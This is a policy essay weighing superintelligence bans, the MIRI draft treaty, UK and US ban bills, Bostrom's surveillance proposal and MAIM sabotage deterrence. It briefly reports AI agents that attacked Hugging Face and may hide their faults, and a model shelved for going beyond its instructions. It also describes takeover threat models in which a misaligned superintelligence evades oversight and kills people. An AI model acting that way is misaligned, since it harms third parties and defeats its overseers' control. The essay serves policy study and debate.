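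American policy is also changing how much China can copy and how much computing power it has. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences work, a US slowdown will slow China less, because Chinese companies will already be relying more on their own research. But the United States will also have a bigger lead to use up. In Gan's model, halving what the follower learns from the leader lengthens the longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15 and reduces the risk after such a pause from 29 to 18 percent.

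New chip controls have a similar effect. Since 19 November, a US rule has restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* estimates that such remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's work who said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to nine months.

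These delays would give the United States more room to slow down in 2027. They also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips and do its own research. Analysts whom Lin cites expect Huawei's systems to fill part of the shortage by then. If China no longer needed American chips or models, it wouldn't slow down just because American companies did.

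## Proposals for a worldwide ban on superintelligence

Most plans for a slowdown assume that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, and aim to delay it and make it safer. Campaigners for a ban want to prohibit building it until scientists know how to control it, and some want to prohibit it permanently. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who founded the pro-ban non-profit ControlAI, argues that slowing down alone would do nothing about the danger of extinction.

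Miotti's claim goes too far, because in Gan's models a slowdown greatly lowers the risk if companies spend the extra time on safety research. But Miotti has a point about plans that only delay development, since companies could still end up building superintelligence without having learned to control it. A slowdown answers his criticism only if it also requires developers to meet a safety standard before they continue. Plan A comes close, since its pause lasts until someone solves alignment.

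### Why one mistake might be the last

The case for a ban rests largely on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that developers grow an AI through training and can neither read its goals nor set them directly. Training rewards behaviour, and the resulting drives may match what developers wanted only under training conditions. Evolution similarly favoured human ancestors who liked sugar because it gave them energy, but people now buy sweeteners that provide none.

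A superintelligence whose goals had gone astray in this way could have reason to kill people without hating them, because they use resources it could use and might build a rival to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be capable enough to win any conflict. If it did, nobody could learn from the mistake, so methods that developers had tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one that could kill everyone.

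Critics of this reasoning mostly dispute that there would be only one try. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a faulty AI to reveal its faults through small failures long before anyone trusts it with power. Kokotajlo accepts much more of the argument but hopes that expert-level AI can do most of the alignment work. Both views depend on lessons from weaker systems applying to stronger ones. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people noticed it because the agents weren't yet good enough at hiding.

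In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who also work at MIRI, argue that a ban doesn't require the book's certainty. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify one. But a ban has to be better than the other ways of reducing the risk, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and a careful slowdown would cut it to 3 percent. A ban could then remove at most another 3 percentage points, so a 4 percent chance that it leads to a catastrophic war would make it the worse choice. If the risk is 90 percent and a slowdown would only cut it to 60 percent, a ban could be worth far greater dangers. How harsh a ban people should accept therefore depends heavily on how certain they are about the book's argument.

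### What the draft agreement would prohibit

Scher and colleagues drafted the articles of a treaty to show what a ban would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections.

The rules for training depend on the number of computing operations. The table compares them with what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do.

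| Training run | Time on 16 H100 chips | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Up to a week | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | A week to two years | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10^24 | Over two years | Prohibited |
| Over 10^23, on a model older than the agreement | Over 10 weeks | Prohibited |

The limit of 10^24 is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times the compute this limit allows, and by mid-2025 at least 50 models had passed the limit. People could keep using those models, but training another one on that scale would require an exemption, which the technical body could grant for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

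To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips, but they might have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. They would also check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring electricity use, and rerunning work that operators had declared. If they couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The council could limit how many chips the world makes each year, which would help with Gan's problem that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate.

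The draft would also require member countries to prohibit or closely monitor research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites that inspectors might miss, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

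### Catching and stopping violators

The United States and China would each rely partly on their own spies and satellites, because neither would trust the other's declarations. The technical body would pool information from whistleblowers, sales records and inspections. It would need the council's approval for challenge inspections of suspicious sites. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do work the treaty restricts, monitor where they work now, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

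Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, it could disrupt the project by other means, such as sabotage. Gathering chips in known places makes this easier, since the coalition would know what to disable. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, to reduce the chance of an unnecessary attack.

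The ban would last until building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that before the ban ends, alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems for years and should agree on which methods work. Governments should have strong controls on misuse, and the first superintelligence should come from a cautious project that the whole world can monitor. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions to negotiators, who might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

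### Why its authors would not wait

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities, so a government that waits for proof may get it too late. This is their answer to the many people who would accept a ban once the danger was clear. They make a similar argument against relying on resilience. Defenders might eventually secure every important computer system, but attackers with good AI could strike before then, and some weapons may always be easier to use than to stop.

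They also think a ban gets harder to enforce with every year of delay. There will be more chips in more places, and governments may build secret data centres. Most importantly, inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than they can tell what people use an existing one for. The draft concentrates on training because, when Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If those models could, inspectors would also have to prevent people from using them for restricted research, which would be far more intrusive.

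That may already be necessary. METR's researchers believe help from AI explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This supports the warning about delay but also means the 2025 draft may not be strict enough for 2027.

### The costs they admit

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, which Bostrom thinks could provide cures that people are waiting for. It would also end America's lead in AI, hurt the industry and its investors, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They concede that an authoritarian government could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers.

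The ban's proponents think the present course is more likely than a ban to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they estimate that between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to someone who would let the companies race, but it is less convincing to someone who favors a slowdown with outside evaluators and limits on compute, which would also reduce that danger and would require fewer powers over researchers.

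They also admit that governments don't yet want such an agreement. They propose building up to it through smaller steps, starting with measures that make each country's AI work more visible to the others.

### From an open letter to two bills

In October 2025 campaigners published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. The idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but the letter did not include a draft law.

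Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with an American bill on 23 September. The British column in the table uses the drafters' text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Several details in the American column come from a Hong Kong report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, and from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

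| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Also restricted | Automated AI research, and improvements in skills such as hacking and manipulation | AI that can evade shutdown, improve itself or help design weapons of mass destruction |
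| Maximum for individuals | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum for companies | £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus daily fines | Dissolution and loss of assets |
| Other countries | Ministers must seek a worldwide ban | US policy would be to seek international agreements |

These penalties are much harsher than those in existing AI laws. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a British fine of $5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The American bill would also pause work on any model trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules. Companies couldn't even fine-tune such models during the pause. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*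 (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

As of early December 2026, neither country has a ban. More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it wasn't the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers are considering narrower measures on national security. MPs were due to debate the bill at its second reading on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would go little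 further.

In the United States, both chambers sent the bill to committees in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of the ban, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

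President Trump would probably veto the Sanders-Casar bill. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He may have meant AI in general, because he said in the same speech that his government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

A national ban would only be a first step. Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* quotes Miotti as saying that a national law doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they think the next developer would catch up within a couple of years.

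### Banning something nobody can define

Opponents can object that a law shouldn't send people to prison for building something nobody can identify. The American definition, as its sponsors quote it, doesn't specify which humans an AI must exceed or how a court should count the domains. In September OpenAI claimed the Navier–Stokes result and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for going beyond its instructions. Whether such systems are superhuman depends on what the court chooses to measure. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes a lower threshold, AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would include systems that are only as good as people.

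The problem with definitions based on power is that nobody can safely test whether an AI could overthrow a government, and the first clear proof might come only after one has. The drafters also haven't settled on one wording. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, describes superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

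Scher and colleagues reply by proposing to ban measurable steps towards superintelligence. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would rarely need that definition. Anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count the operations used in training. Arms control works similarly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so they didn't have to argue over which tests were too dangerous.

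This is a good answer, but it makes the ban much broader than its name suggests. Most of the models that the draft's limits rule out would be harmless. ControlAI's bill avoids a numerical limit on training, but it would require developers to take precautions against any improvement in an AI's ability to hack that an expert would judge "material". Defenders need much the same ability so they can find flaws before attackers do. Deliberately trying to improve it could count as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. A penalty that severe needs a clearer legal standard than an expert's opinion of what is material.

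### Better algorithms and the limits on compute

Limits on compute weaken as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years. A run of 10^24 operations could then produce a model that now takes 10^26, and a week on 16 unmonitored chips could produce one that now takes 10^24. The draft is a year old, so negotiators would have to cut its limits by about two thirds to get the same protection.

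That is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed the fall in the compute requirement to a factor of 1.3 a year, the hundredfold fall would take about 17.5 years. Governments would have much more time, but they would still have to keep lowering the limits. Inspectors could estimate how fast to lower them by studying the medium-sized models that the agreement allows.

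The reply is weaker against a sudden discovery. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues admit that another such advance could come with little warning, and that a wholly different way of building AI might need so little compute that the agreement would fail. Since no limit on chips can solve this, a ban would delay superintelligence only for as long as AI needs rare and expensive hardware, and nobody knows how long that will be.

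### Whether anyone would lift the ban

A ban that nobody ever lifted could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Scher and colleagues say they want a halt that ends when it is safe to continue. They add that world leaders could end it sooner if alignment turned out to be easier than expected.

The draft's voting rule would require both the United States and China to agree before the limits could be relaxed, so either could keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a country that was behind in AI when the ban began might prefer never to restart the race. The agreement could instead expire every ten years unless both countries renewed it, but then either could end it while superintelligence was still dangerous. Someone who fears extinction much more than stagnation should prefer the draft's rule.

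The condition about alignment may also be difficult to meet. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when scientists can study the dangerous system itself, but the agreement would prevent anyone from building it. Researchers could still study existing large models, but success with those might not persuade someone who accepts the book's argument, because the final test would still be on a more powerful system.

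The national bills address this objection less fully. The American bill calls its ban permanent, and ControlAI's text has no clause for lifting the ban. A later Congress or Parliament could repeal either law, which is a real safeguard. Repeal would be less useful once a treaty was in force, because a country that left the treaty would lose access to chips and might face sabotage.

### Policing research

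Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", and many scientists would put it more strongly. Medicine, physics and engineering now use methods for training AI, and a better way to train a model of proteins might also improve a language model. A researcher might not know whether a project was restricted until the technical body decided, and the body could change the restrictions. A footnote in the draft even suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

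Defenders of research limits reply that the alternative could be worse for liberty. If anyone could publish better training methods, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them or give up on the ban. Restricting the work of tens of thousands of specialists would be less intrusive than watching billions of people's computers. But this argument shows only that a lasting ban needs limits on research, which an opponent can take as a reason to reject the ban.

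Historical precedents partly support both sides. The draft cites American law on nuclear secrets, under which information about atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. That rule has lasted since 1946, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is constitutional. The draft also cites the export rules that restricted encryption until 1996, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as a warning. If AI research is more like encryption than like bomb design, the ban could hold back useful technology on a larger scale than the encryption rules did.

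Governments could reduce the harm by relying less on punishment. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they wouldn't sell their skills. A similar scheme paying 50,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $25 billion a year. That is expensive, but it would give the people most able to break the ban a good reason to comply, and many of them could work on alignment.

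## Prevention by surveillance and by threat of sabotage

A ban on superintelligence gets harder to enforce as AI needs fewer chips, and some countries may never join it. In principle, governments could still enforce the ban by watching everyone closely enough to stop any dangerous act in time, but this would greatly reduce people's liberty. If some countries don't join, rival states could threaten to disable each other's AI projects, at some risk of war.

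### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw one yet, and that it can't put a ball back once it is drawn.

Nuclear weapons are his main example. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. A government could close every physics department and confiscate glass, but the students sent home would soon work out why, and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

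Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

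He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so it need not be an existential catastrophe, but his remedy could cause one.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilization | Nuclear bombs from household materials |
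| Type 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| Type 2b | Huge numbers of people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden fatal effect that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI could create several of these types of vulnerability. An AI that helped anyone design a deadly virus would be Type 1. Bostrom puts the race to superintelligence under Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

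### Why ordinary government might fail

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. He guesses that halving their number through persuasion or treatment would cut the risk that they devastate civilization (his Type 1 risk) by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be. It might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to all 8 billion, a range of almost four powers of ten, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would prevent the devastation only if there were enough of them to cause it but fewer than twice as many as needed. A factor of two is 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 8 percent of the range, so halving would make the difference in about 8 percent of cases.

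Other remedies are also incomplete. Ending all invention would mean permanent stagnation. Governments can slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, as Buterin also wants, but that won't be enough if attacking stays easier than defending. Controls on materials work for uranium but not for materials as common as glass. Secrecy mostly just delays a dangerous discovery, since someone else can make it too.

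Bostrom concludes that a general solution needs policing that stops nearly every dangerous act before it happens, and global governance that can compel states to cooperate. Preventing some dangers would require both. For example, if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone at risk.

### A camera around every neck

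Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings. The software blurs intimate body parts. Other people and AI systems watch the officers. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of what else a state could do with such a device.

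He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes. But he doesn't show that anyone could run it for $140 a person, and the figure excludes the harm from lost privacy and wrongful arrests.

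The system would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose 8,000 people each try to destroy a city. If the police stop 99.9 percent of them, eight cities are still lost. If a single successful attempt could kill everyone, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the chance of disaster below 1 percent. Software would have to recognise a weapon that nobody had seen before, without flagging millions of people who were cooking or repairing a radio.

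Bostrom also mentions the cruder policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. That could mean imprisoning up to 99 innocent people for each real plotter, or nearly 800,000 for 8,000 plotters. He expects the public would strongly support such a ratio once a few great cities had been destroyed. He is probably right, but frightened people may also accept it when the danger is much smaller.

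Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because a system like this would take many years to build. A blogger could explain tomorrow how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, which would leave hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve its use and by showing officials only the information they need. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. But a panicked government could also strip the safeguards from an existing system.

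He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should do any of this. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

### A tyranny with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan studies how that could happen in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. The Panopticon is meant to suppress only what almost everyone condemns, but it would be an extremely effective tool for a government that did want to remake its citizens.

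80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's view that past totalitarian regimes ended because a foreign army defeated them or because a new leader relaxed control, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. New leaders did this partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better. A later version of the profile adds resistance as a cause.

In a draft he quoted on the blog Econlib (2005), Caplan describes a dilemma for a totalitarian regime that wants to last. It needs successors who believe in the system, but while free countries exist, it has to let future leaders learn about them, which could weaken their belief, or fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma because there would be no free countries to learn about. Surveillance and better lie detection could help it exclude anyone who wasn't a true believer. Longer lives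 would make successions rarer, and the medicine Bostrom hopes superintelligence will provide would presumably extend dictators' lives as well.

Caplan thinks the main political danger is progress towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. Bostrom's two general remedies therefore come very close to what Caplan most fears. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours consider a perpetual tyranny much less likely, but the two estimates are not directly comparable because Caplan's includes tyrannies that eventually end.

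The regime also doesn't have to last forever to be an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts it as one if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, including after it falls. If people could still recover those chances, he would call it a dark age.

Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the justification for world government. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, and he points out that many countries that "did nothing" about poverty grew rich anyway. This lesson is weak guidance for a danger that allows only one mistake. He also wrote in 2008 that, of the threats covered in the book containing his chapter, which included AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility can accept everything he says about tyranny and still weigh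 the two risks differently.

### What would make the trade worthwhile

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone invents a Type 1 weapon that would end humanity, and that universal surveillance would prevent the disaster 80 percent of the time. Surveillance would then reduce existential risk by 8 percentage points. By Bostrom's maxipok rule, it is worth having only if it raises the chance of permanent tyranny by less than 8 points.

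Narrower measures would reduce what surveillance could add. Bostrom suggests starting with these, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. If such measures cut the 10 percent risk to 3 percent, surveillance would remove only another 2.4 percentage points, and the acceptable risk of tyranny would also fall to 2.4 percent. The case for surveillance is weaker still if the weapon would kill a billion people but leave the rest able to rebuild. Preventing those deaths might still justify a lot of surveillance, but hardly a large risk of permanent tyranny.

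*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions two of the argument's premises. It points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true but not very comforting, because Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and one success could be enough. The paper also says we may not have to assume that technology will keep developing. This objection is more useful for AI, because as long as the most advanced systems need large data centres, governments can restrain AI development without watching everyone.

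*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects out of concern for political liberty, which many people defend because it promotes technological progress. If progress is extremely dangerous, the fact that liberty promotes it becomes a reason to restrict liberty. A commenter on the essay replies that Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary only against an invention like a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions. The correction is fair, and it makes the argument depend on how likely such an invention is.

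Separate national systems would be safer than a single world authority because people could still compare their own country with others, which Caplan thinks helped to weaken earlier regimes. But any country that opted out would leave a gap, so surveillance has to cover the whole world to stop every attacker. If that led to a worldwide tyranny, it would be the hardest kind to escape.

### Mutual sabotage

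*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that rival states may restrain each other from building superintelligence even without a world government to stop them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would probably threaten to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent threat to its survival. A state that expects this response has less to gain from seeking such dominance.

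Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither attacks. Under MAIM, countries threaten to stop a rival's AI project, by anything from covert interference to physical damage, rather than to kill the rival's people.

The threat of sabotage is less terrible than the threat of nuclear retaliation, but it is also less stable. A country with nuclear missiles hidden on submarines can wait in a crisis because it can still retaliate later. Bostrom notes that American war plans favored striking first much more strongly before both superpowers acquired such secure forces in the mid-1960s. A country that relies on sabotage has the same reason to strike early, since a rival that finishes its superintelligence may be able to block any attack.

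Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to reduce the danger by having states announce in advance how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. If mutual deterrence works, it has an advantage over a race because it slows both countries down, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. The paper considers the strategy promising despite its dangers.

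### Seeing the danger in time

A state can sabotage a project only if it knows about it early enough. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that detecting projects in time is harder than the strategy's proponents acknowledge. Events in 2026 support him. A government that relied on OpenAI's public statements in October would have learned three weeks late that the company had ended its pause, although a foreign intelligence agency might have found out sooner. Watching for huge new pretraining runs isn't enough either, because models can improve greatly after pretraining.

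States also have to agree on what would provoke an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts the strategy's picture of the rivalry but finds its red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. AI improves gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. If the line is too low, states will threaten ordinary commercial projects, and if it is too high, the attack may come too late. Governments could base the line on the capability limits that OpenAI and Amodei proposed in November, but each would still need a way to measure its rival's unreleased models.

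Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so sabotage that leaves no trace doesn't warn anyone, and an accident can look like sabotage. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese AI project without orders, Beijing might reasonably conclude that the US government had sent them.

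These doubts compound. If a state has a 70 percent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time, a 70 percent chance of being willing to act, and a 70 percent chance of succeeding if it does, it has only a 34 percent chance of stopping the project. As in Gan's model of a pause, odds like these may deter a cautious government, but sabotage wouldn't reliably stop one that went ahead anyway.

### Whether a strike would start a war

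*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress rather than halt it for good, and that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Each state therefore has a reason to protect its projects as heavily as it can, but doing so pushes its rivals towards more violent means.

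Repeated attacks on a rival's AI project can do more harm than good even if the first was justified. Suppose the project has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and an attack that delays it by a year gives researchers time to cut this to 8 percent. The attack saves 160 million lives in expectation. If it also has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people, it causes 100 million expected deaths, so on these numbers it is worth making. But if the project starts again and another year's delay would cut the risk only from 8 to 7 percent, a second attack would save 80 million lives in expectation and still cause 100 million expected deaths.

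MIRI also doubts that the threat is credible. A government may well hesitate to attack a nuclear power over an AI project whose danger its own experts dispute, and the threat won't deter a rival that expects this hesitation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the critics by arguing that states will be tempted to use sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the right measures could redirect that temptation into a stable system of deterrence. This is a good reply to someone who assumes that the alternative is peaceful competition, but it depends on a prediction about what governments will do, which Wildeford disputes. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI among technologists, and contrasts it with more cautious views. If governments wouldn't otherwise plan sabotage,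 a doctrine that leads them to expect it could make the world more dangerous.

The measures meant to stabilise MAIM also bring it close to a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft ban and Plan A already combine inspections with provisions for disabling AI facilities. Agreed thresholds and inspections would answer much of the criticism about red lines and visibility. But to agree on them, rivals would have to settle some of the hardest parts of a treaty, and if they failed, they would be left with the least stable version of the threat.
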